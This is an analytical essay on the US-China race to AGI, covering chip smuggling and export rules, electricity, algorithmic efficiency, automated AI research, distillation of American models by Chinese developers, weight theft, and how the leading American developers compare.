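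The weakest input to Epoch AI's estimate is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI assumes a range of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Earlier estimates were fairly close to Epoch AI's, but they offer less support than that suggests because the estimates are not independent. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, ChinaTalk extended that figure to 2025, and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from CNAS.

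Trade records give a more independent check on the scale of smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the missing $3.2 billion bought as much computing power per dollar as in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone. Smuggling therefore looks likely to total hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, but the trade data can't show whether the number is closer to 300,000 or a million.

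### Rented computing power and the rules in force

Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. An October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries of chips meant for companies headquartered in China, but did not specify whether renting the chips counted. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), data centres then multiplied in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, partly to serve Chinese customers. It is unclear how much computing capacity Chinese developers rent.

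The United States moved to close this route in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on the 19th. At the start of December the main rules were these:

- Sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, even for sites elsewhere. For chips better than the H200, officials normally refuse.
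- For the H200 and similar chips, officials decide case by case under the January rule.
- Sellers need a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to such companies. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.
- Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence unless the customer's parent company is American. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities.
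- Manufacturers and packagers need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the designer is not on an approved or authorised list, which makes it harder for a Chinese company to order chips from TSMC through a front.

The threshold for data centres is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. A training run of Grok 4's size would take more than 50 years on that many chips. A Chinese company could serve customers from many separate sites that are each under the limit, but it could not combine them for one large training run, because the rule adds up data centres that share a workload (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule also covers chips already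 installed abroad if their operator later starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit.

The legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, and had asked Congress for new powers. Enforcement will also be hard, since data centre operators have to find out who ultimately owns each customer.

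Even if the rule fails, a generous estimate is that China would add about 3.1 million H100-equivalents in a year, or roughly 14% of what Nvidia makes. This assumes that other Chinese chipmakers together match Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents, that all 880,000 licensed chips arrive, and that smuggling continues at its 2025 rate. Rented chips would add to the total, but they are the source Washington can most easily reduce.

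Chan argues that the controls slow China now but may speed up its chip industry in the longer run, because they give Chinese developers a reason to work with Chinese chipmakers. He is probably right about the incentive, though China had already set a goal in 2014, well before the controls, of leading in semiconductors by 2030. If someone builds AGI before 2030, China's lack of access to foreign chips will have mattered more than any factories it was still building.

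### Electricity

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and some people expect this to help it develop AGI first. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, replies that China has less electricity per person, that industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and that power can't make up for missing chips. Her first two points are weak, because a data centre needs a few hundred megawatts in one place, and a country with China's record of building power stations can supply that regardless of how much electricity its average household uses.

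Her point about chips is much stronger. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Huawei's data centre at Horinger draws about 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts. China's power stations produce more than 1,000 gigawatts on average, so extra electricity would add no computing power. Abundant power does make it easier for China to use inefficient chips. Horinger needs roughly twice as much power for each H100-equivalent as OpenAI's data centres, which needed about 1.1 kilowatts at the end of 2025.

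American companies have more trouble getting electricity than chips. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026 would draw about 7 gigawatts before cooling and networking if each used 1,200 watts, the rating of a B300, and most of them go to the United States. The country generates far more than that, but delivering a gigawatt to a single site is difficult because transmission lines, substations and gas turbines can take years to arrive. Chips lose much of their value in the meantime. Companies can pay for on-site generators or build in other countries, which the November rule's exemption for American-owned companies leaves them room to do. Paying to avoid grid delays is easier for them than buying an EUV machine is for China.

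Memory may hold back American growth for longer. The chief executive of SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia gets about half of the world's HBM but is still cutting the memory specifications of its next flagship chip because of cost and limited supply. The shortage slows everyone, but it gives China little chance to catch up, since Chinese chipmakers have even less memory. Electricity could matter more after 2030. If China had its own EUV machines and enough HBM by then, and American sites were still waiting for grid connections, China could bring new chips into use faster than the United States.

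## Researchers, better algorithms and AI that does AI research

A developer with fewer chips can still compete if it gets more out of each one. Researchers put chips and methods on a single scale by calculating effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain

The efficiency gain is the factor by which better algorithms and training data have cut the compute needed for a given level of capability. If a new method gets the same result from a third of the FLOP, a run of 10^26 FLOP with that method matches a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP with the old one. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain, so fourfold growth in physical compute and a threefold efficiency gain would together give twelvefold growth in effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a deliberately conservative estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

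### How fast methods improve

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the usual reference, found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8.4 months, nearly a threefold gain each year. But it covers only a model's first large training run, and its data end in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated about sixfold a year. They combined many benchmarks into a capability score C for each model and assumed that

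C = k × ln(training FLOP) + b,

where k measures how much capability extra compute buys and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama, since the models in each family share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

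The weak point is k, because the three model families give different values for it. The Llama 2 family implies a fourfold gain each year and the Llama 3.1 family a twentyfold gain. The full range is 1 to 50, where 1 means methods are not improving at all.

Some of the highest estimates measure catch-up, meaning how fast the compute needed for a level of capability falls after a model first reaches it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. For each capability level, it draws a line through the models that successively set the record for least compute. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives 60-fold. Individual lines range from twofold to about 30,000-fold, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of average.

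In the comments on the full post, a critic objected that newer models may be tuned to the benchmarks. Reasoning models also save training compute partly by using more compute when they answer. Even so, the critic's forecast for one benchmark level implied a fall of about 13-fold in a year. The author expected a 20-fold fall, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

Fast catch-up doesn't make anyone first, because it starts only after somebody else has reached the same level. Part of it may come from distillation, or training on the leader's outputs. The rate of progress at the frontier is more relevant. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the author, who worked on several of these estimates, guesses that it is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need methods a year ahead of the leader's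 to match it, or about two years ahead if the rate were threefold.

Smaller developers may also get less out of the same algorithm. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains in efficiency may come from growth in compute rather than a steady flow of inventions. In its experiments, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, mostly from the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

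The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the results for the last five orders of magnitude are extrapolated. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's gain at only 10 to 50 times at large scale. In both accounts, the gain still grows with the size of the training run. If so, a developer that can't afford large runs would miss much of the benefit of published algorithms. Better data probably explains some of the progress too, since models kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little.

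### Whether a smaller developer can out-invent a larger one

DeepSeek is the best evidence that better algorithms can make up for less computing power. In January 2025 it released R1, which came close on some benchmarks to o1, the first reasoning model, released by OpenAI four months earlier. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and o1's at perhaps ten times that, though the o1 figure is speculative.

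But DeepSeek was pursuing a result that OpenAI had already shown was possible. To be first, a developer has to find out what works before anyone else has demonstrated it, which takes many experiments. Followers need experiments too. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, spend much more on compute for experiments than for final training runs. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the two combined.

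Scarce compute does have the benefit of pushing researchers towards risky ideas that use less of it, such as DeepSeek's MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. A developer whose training runs cost many times more has a stronger reason to stay with a proven recipe. But a larger rival can adopt the idea as soon as it is public, and DeepSeek publishes much of its work. If both gain equally from it, a tenfold gap in compute between them remains.

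Epoch AI concludes that a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute probably can't keep up at the frontier, though another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that. This seems right as long as ideas spread within months. The smaller developer would have to keep finding better methods and keep them secret, for a year or two at the rates above.

### Researchers

Developers with more chips also attract researchers more easily. Qian cites a study of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, which found that 87 still did in 2025. People of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year, so the American lead depends partly on their staying.

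Some prominent researchers have returned to China, including Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. The study suggests that they are exceptions among those who had already left. But it leaves out researchers who never left China, and DeepSeek's success suggests that China can train very good researchers.

DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. A small team can do excellent work, but it can follow up fewer ideas at once. Pay is also lower in China. Qian puts salaries there at roughly an eighth of American ones, but Epoch AI finds a much smaller gap for junior researchers, who earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, junior pay at DeepSeek is about half that at the two American companies. Both estimates could be right if the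 gap is much wider for senior staff.

Higher pay would only partly help Chinese laboratories attract researchers because, as Qian points out, researchers with little compute are less free to try new ideas.

### Training data and practice tasks

China's surveillance system and huge online platforms probably give it little data advantage for the first large training run, although some people expect them to help. Developers in both countries train on largely the same internet data, and Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, according to Qian. Platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers, and Chinese companies have little incentive to share data with one another.

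Post-training needs more specialised material, such as task environments for reinforcement learning. In one such environment, the model might have to repair a faulty program until it passes a set of tests. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including these environments, and the supplier Surge AI alone has had revenue of more than $1 billion. Qian describes China's post-training data industry as being at a very early stage.

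A well-funded newcomer could buy much of this material, so data looks like a smaller barrier than chips. A leading laboratory's records of its own research are harder to buy. They show which experiments its researchers tried, what went wrong and how they fixed it, so they are useful for training a model to do AI research.

### AI that does AI research

If AI can do the work of AI researchers, a developer can expand its research capacity by adding chips. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems do more of the research and use it to build better systems, which then do still more research. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic are among the paper's many co-authors, so some of them know the work first-hand but also have a stake in it.

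AI reportedly wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. Anthropic also tracks the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities.

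The companies made these measurements themselves, and the share of work done by AI does not show how much faster the work gets done. If people still do the slowest steps, AI could do a quarter of the work and save much less than a quarter of the time. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

#### Whether the loop could sustain itself

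Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or people. They multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, which gives 1.
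- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, a tenfold efficiency gain is then worth about 15 points.
- The response of research to capability is how much more productive research becomes with each extra point on the index.

The third quantity must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on the speed-ups engineers report. That makes the product about 0.6, so the loop adds to progress but would fade without more chips or people. They also find that the return has been rising recently.

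The result depends heavily on the efficiency estimates, which are uncertain. If efficiency improves tenfold a year while research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop already sustains itself. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold.

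Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits the problem in two. AI has to be able to do a growing share of research tasks, because otherwise the tasks left to people hold everything up. It also has to do them with less and less compute, because otherwise a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Each condition has a return that must exceed 1:

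efficiency return = λη/β

capability return = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

Here β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ falls when researchers duplicate one another's work. As AI technology advances, each chip's research output grows at rate η, and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks at rate μ. The last parameter, σ, measures how well progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another.

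Tadepalli estimates a capability return of 3.45 (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and an efficiency return of 1.07 (95% range 0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. They held in 0% of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. His model leaves out the compute that developers need for training and experiments, so the loop could stall even where both conditions hold. Training runs of three months or more would also slow the loop.

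#### What this would do to a lead

The loop can matter in a race even if it doesn't sustain itself. Suppose two developers are six months apart and AI lets only the leader work 1.5 times as fast. After a year, the lead has grown to a year of progress at the old pace. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about 18 months if AI did all the research, returns stayed at the levels estimated from past data and no other bottleneck emerged. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at today's pace.

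The number of chips also matters here. Once AI reaches expert level in AI research, with running costs similar to today's, a single leading developer could have enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, by one estimate. A rival with the same model and a tenth of the chips could run a tenth as many. In practice, the rival's model would probably be weaker too.

Followers can also speed up their research with AI, including models that the leaders sell. That should limit how much the gap widens, unless the leaders keep their best models for themselves. Faster AI research also might not lead straight to AGI. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI becomes extremely good at optimising algorithms and at other work that a computer can check quickly, but improves more slowly elsewhere. The leader could then pull far ahead in programming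 and mathematics and still not have AGI.

### If AGI needs a new idea

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who long led AI research at Meta, does not think large language models are a viable path to human-level intelligence. If he is right, the leading developers are spending much of their money on the wrong kind of system. The missing idea could then come from a university or start-up in almost any country with good researchers, and chip counts would be a poor guide to who will find it.

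The record so far favours large developers. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models based on the transformer, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with compute, and reasoning models. Epoch AI concedes that some of these ideas may not have needed much compute to think of. A smaller group might therefore have had them first, though none did.

A new idea also has to be tested at large scale. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. An inventor without many chips would have to borrow or rent them for the test, perhaps from a rival.

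Rivals would also be quick to copy a success. After DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team took about seven months to build a similar program, RoseTTAFold, from only a broad outline of the original design. It scored about 80% on an accuracy measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Several developers released reasoning models within months of o1. According to hearsay reported by an Epoch AI author, Anthropic needed only about two weeks.

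A large developer that recognised the value of another group's new method could start a big training run at once and finish it in perhaps three months. The inventors might still win if the large developers dismissed the method, or if it needed so little compute that the inventors could build the whole system before anyone noticed. If the method required large runs, a group with 1,000 H100s would need a hundredfold efficiency gain to match a rival with 100,000, and would have to keep that gain to itself. Epoch AI considers it rare for an innovation to make up even a tenfold gap in compute.

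## How much a follower gains by copying the leader

A developer that can't out-invent the leader can still copy it by reading its papers, hiring its staff, training on its model's outputs or stealing the model itself. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides the capability of Chinese models into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through channels like these. Nobody can observe the copied part directly. One way to estimate it is to compare a follower's actual lag with the lag expected from its compute alone.

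### The lead that compute should give

Suppose the leader has R times the follower's compute, and effective compute grows g-fold a year for both. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown R-fold. That takes t years, where g^t = R, so

months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly growth of effective compute)

If physical compute grows fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage in compute gives a lead of about 12 months. The threefold efficiency gain is in line with *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which lists three estimates ranging from about threefold to fourfold.

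| Yearly growth of effective compute | Lead with 10 times the compute | Lead with 16 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 12 months | 14 months |
| 15-fold | 10 months | 12 months |
| 40-fold | 7 months | 9 months |

The last row combines fourfold growth in physical compute with a tenfold yearly gain from better methods, which is a high estimate for the frontier.

Because the lead depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio, even large changes in the ratio have modest effects. At 15-fold annual growth, halving the leader's advantage shortens the lead by only three months. ChinaTalk similarly argues that, under proposals to slow American AI development, companies that gave up a large share of their compute would lose less ground than people might expect.

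The formula assumes that the ratio stays constant and that both sides always have equally good methods. In practice, the follower learns of many methods late, so it should be further behind than the formula predicts.

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. From the past relationship between compute and capability, IFP predicts an American lead of about 13 months, which is how long a 16-fold increase takes if effective compute grows 13-fold a year. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the actual gap at about six and a half months, so something other than compute seems to save the followers about half a year.

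### Published methods, hired staff and second-hand data

A follower doesn't have to discover a method that the leader has published, but it still needs chips to use it. Epoch AI points out that a follower that understood a new model's methods on the day of release might still need three months to train its own version, while the leader kept improving. Leaders also read followers' papers, so publication doesn't clearly favour either side.

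A newly hired researcher can bring unpublished knowledge, including which experiments failed, but the new employer still lacks the old one's chips, software and data. Some researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French developer with much less compute, while others have left universities for the largest companies.

According to ChinaTalk, leading developers pay a premium for the newest training datasets and task environments, which suppliers often sell more widely and far more cheaply months later. A laboratory that waits might pay a tenth of the price and spend the savings elsewhere, but it can't get ahead this way because the leader has already trained on the material.

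### Open-weight models

With an open-weight model, a follower can skip the first large training run and start with post-training. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports unverified claims from industry insiders that two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 and Zhipu's GLM 5, build on DeepSeek's published models. By this account, some laboratories would rather wait for DeepSeek's next release than pay for their own frontier run.

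Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. The uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which is too wide to measure a single model's lag to the month.

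The true lag is probably longer than four months, because Epoch AI dates models by their release. ChinaTalk adds about two months to its estimate of the American lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months. A follower that builds on open weights therefore starts well behind the frontier. It also usually lacks the model's training data, and it depends on other developers continuing to publish. Meta seems to be backing away from open releases, and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same.

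### Distillation

Distillation lets a follower learn from closed models. In the strict technical sense, the student model learns to match the probabilities the teacher model assigns to every possible next token, but commercial services don't reveal these, so followers train on the teacher's text instead. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four uses of a stronger model: writing practice material, supplying step-by-step reasoning to imitate, cleaning training data, and grading the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

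The best public evidence of what distillation can do comes from DeepSeek, which used its R1 model to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active weights | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
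| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model came close to matching its teacher, but the smaller ones did much worse. A later IFP report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), concludes that export controls on chips also limit what China can gain from distillation, because a developer short of compute has to train smaller students.

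On some tests, distillation cut the compute needed by orders of magnitude. Across a broad range of abilities, though, Epoch AI weakly guesses that the saving is several-fold and probably less than tenfold. Distilled models may also do well on the benchmarks their developers had in mind but worse elsewhere. For example, OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

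### The disclosed campaigns

OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission. Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations since then. In February 2026 it said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

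In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. By September, its count for Alibaba was 151 million, according to ChinaTalk. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives Anthropic's total for five Chinese firms as more than 180 million messages in five months. The September figures may include the June exchanges.

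These are Anthropic's own counts and attributions, and outsiders can't check them. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has asked Congress to penalise them. Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate that the American companies regarded the activity as a breach of their terms of service.

Alibaba did not respond when the state-run Global Times asked for comment. The newspaper's report, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called Anthropic's accusations an attempt to hold back China's technology and said that distillation is common across the industry. Several Chinese laboratories deny relying on it, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

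Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, provides evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic: Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 in which researchers describe how they distilled the reasoning of leading models. The practice is clearly real, though its exact scale is uncertain.

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who harvest outputs. Anthropic says early evidence suggests distillers get 90–99% less data. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to below 1%. The safeguards may cost Anthropic 5–7% of its revenue, and it expects attackers to find ways around them. Coding is especially hard to protect, because a paying customer has to receive the code and can test whether it works.

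### How much distillation is worth

IFP estimates, based partly on the R1 experiments, that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of the 13-month lead. That lead rests on a 16-fold compute advantage, so recovering half of it is equivalent to a fourfold compute gain (4 × 4 = 16). This fits Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving, but both estimates rely on the same few experiments.

Fist and colleagues use different figures, putting the American advantage in compute at about tenfold and the lead at eight months. They cite an American industry estimate that countering distillation could add another seven months. The industry would benefit from stronger protection, so its estimate deserves some caution. Added to the eight months, it implies a lead of 15 months without distillation, whereas the formula gives 10 to 12 months for a tenfold advantage at the two slower growth rates. Saif Khan,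 a co-author of the report, told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation.

These figures all depend heavily on the rate of progress. If effective compute grows 40-fold a year, a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of only nine months. The actual gap is six and a half months, so all kinds of copying combined would save the follower two and a half months.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI doubts that distillation is a crucial factor. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he estimates that the exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February came to 150–400 billion tokens, a substantial amount compared with the 20 billion tokens of similar material used for his institute's Olmo 3. But he points out that a teacher model's outputs sometimes make the student model trained on them worse, and that in reinforcement learning,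 where most of the compute goes, the student has to learn from its own attempts.

Beren Millidge, whose company Zyphra also distils, doesn't expect massive harm to Chinese progress if American companies cut off access to their models. Reinforcement learning can't begin until a model succeeds at a task at least occasionally, and he thinks distilled examples mostly get it to that point. An early version of DeepSeek's R1 learned to reason without them, though less efficiently. Millidge thinks Chinese developers distil because it is cheaper than paying human experts, of whom China has plenty. Chan also told Congress that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain what Chinese laboratories have achieved.

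CNAS replies that companies in such a competitive market would be unlikely to invest in distillation if it didn't pay off. This shows that distillation is worth its cost, which is low compared with buying chips, but not that it saves six months. CNAS's point about grading is more convincing, because a student model that learns from its own attempts still benefits when a stronger model grades them. Distillation probably saves Chinese developers some months, but the evidence is too weak to support a figure as precise as 6.5.

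A proper test would train the same model twice, with and without distilled data, which CNAS says would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The new safeguards offer a cheaper but less controlled test. If they hold and the gap stays the same, the sceptics were right. If the gap grows, it may be unclear why, because the American rule on renting chips abroad took effect at almost the same time. Ahmed's report that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind cites both export controls and the crackdown on distillation.

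### Stolen secrets and stolen weights

A stolen training recipe would give a follower the details that published papers omit, but the follower would still have to assemble the data and chips and carry out the training run. Stolen weights are much more valuable because the thief can run the finished model immediately, without the loss of ability that comes from distilling it into another model. The thief could also take a model that its developer had not released.

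Fist and colleagues judge that well-resourced groups with state backing can already steal model weights and that AI companies can't prevent it. No commercial AI data centre comes close to the highest security level defined by the research organisation RAND. RAND estimates that a secure data centre for running models would cost $37–50 million as a demonstration and $277–345 million at enterprise scale. A leading developer could afford the larger sum, which is about 2% of what OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025. However, a facility of that size could protect only a small part of such a developer's operations.

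The thief matches the capability of the model it stole on the day of the theft. If it only runs that model, it then falls a month further behind the leader each month. It could improve the model with more post-training, but with a sixteenth of the leader's compute and 15-fold yearly growth, it would need about a year before it could train one as good from scratch.

### Whether copying can put a follower ahead

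Epoch AI concludes that a follower can take the lead only through its own innovations, but that copying makes this easier by bringing it closer. If distillation is worth a fourfold increase in compute, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute needs methods only four times as efficient, rather than 16 times, to catch up. Wildeford adds, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, that a distilled model can help the follower build its next model. The Hindustan Times compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may at times move faster than the boat but never overtakes it, although this comparison leaves out followers' own innovations.

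A distilled model sometimes surpasses the model it learned from. Lambert recalls that one version of Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet overtook the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it so well from Opus. But Anthropic had full access to both models, while a rival can learn only from what the leader sells. If a leader close to AGI kept its best model to itself, distillation would help rivals least at that stage. ChinaTalk estimates that if American companies held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would lose roughly six months of fresh material to learn from.

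Theft doesn't have this limitation. Stealing a finished AGI would not make the thief the first to build one, but stealing an earlier model might, if the thief could finish the work before the leader did.

One way for a follower to develop a stolen model faster than its victim would be to have more compute. China as a whole may have more than OpenAI used at the end of 2025. A Chinese government that pooled the country's chips behind one stolen model might have been able to develop it faster than OpenAI. However, the chips are spread over many sites and owners, and OpenAI's compute has been growing very fast.

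A thief with less compute could also win if the leader stopped to wait. Suppose one last training step would take the leader d days, and the thief has the same methods but 1/R of the compute, so it needs R × d days. The leader waits D days before starting, for safety tests or a regulator's approval, and the theft happens on the first day of the wait. The thief finishes first if

R × d < D + d, or d < D / (R − 1)

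If the leader waits 90 days, the upper end of what Amodei initially proposed, a thief with a sixteenth of the leader's compute wins only if the last step would take the leader less than six days. With a quarter of the compute, the limit is 30 days. In practice the thief would probably need longer, because the weights don't include the leader's data or training software. A model that could do AI research by itself might supply some of the missing expertise, which is why Fist and colleagues expect foreign states to prioritize stealing the weights of such a model.

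## The United States: its companies and its government

Most of the models that followers copy come from American companies. The five with the most compute are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and most of them say they want to build AGI. OpenAI says its mission is to build safe and beneficial AGI, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes the heads of Anthropic and Meta stating a similar aim. DeepMind was already one of the largest AGI projects in the 2020 survey. xAI began in 2023 with the vaguer goal of understanding the universe.

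### The five developers compared

The table gives each developer's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scores come from an Epoch AI list that runs to early August 2026, so it leaves out GPT-6 Astra and later models.

| Developer | Best ECI score | Chips | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | Mostly rented | Customers and investors |
| OpenAI | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | Mostly rented | Customers and investors |
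| Google DeepMind | 154.6 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Google's own | Google's other businesses |
| Meta | 154.3 (Muse Spark 1.1) | Mostly its own | Meta's advertising |
| SpaceXAI | 153.9 (Grok 4.5) | Mostly its own | SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in June 2026 |

The top two were seven to nine points ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so that lead equals six or seven months of progress. Two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, also scored higher than any model from those three companies.

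Google looked much stronger by November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships from three companies within ten days: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and Neon on the 18th, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. None of them is best at everything, even by the companies' own figures. Anthropic's results put Carbon ahead of Fable by 53.9% to 51.4% on AutomationBench, the professional-work test. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* cites OpenAI's claim that Astra beats Fable by 5.5 points on a different test of professional work. Companies choose which tests to publish, so these results are weak evidence of who leads. The AutomationBench result is a little more credible, because Anthropic had no obvious reason to publish a number that favours Google.

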